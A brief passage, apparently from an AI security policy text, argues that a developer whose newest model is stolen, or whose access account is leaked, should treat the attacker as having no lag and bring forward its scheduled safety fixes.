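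If a developer has good reason to think that someone has stolen its newest model, it should immediately set the lag to zero for that attacker and bring forward every fix it had scheduled for the months before open-weight models caught up. It should do the same if an account with access to the model is leaked, until it has closed the account and worked out what the attacker did with it.
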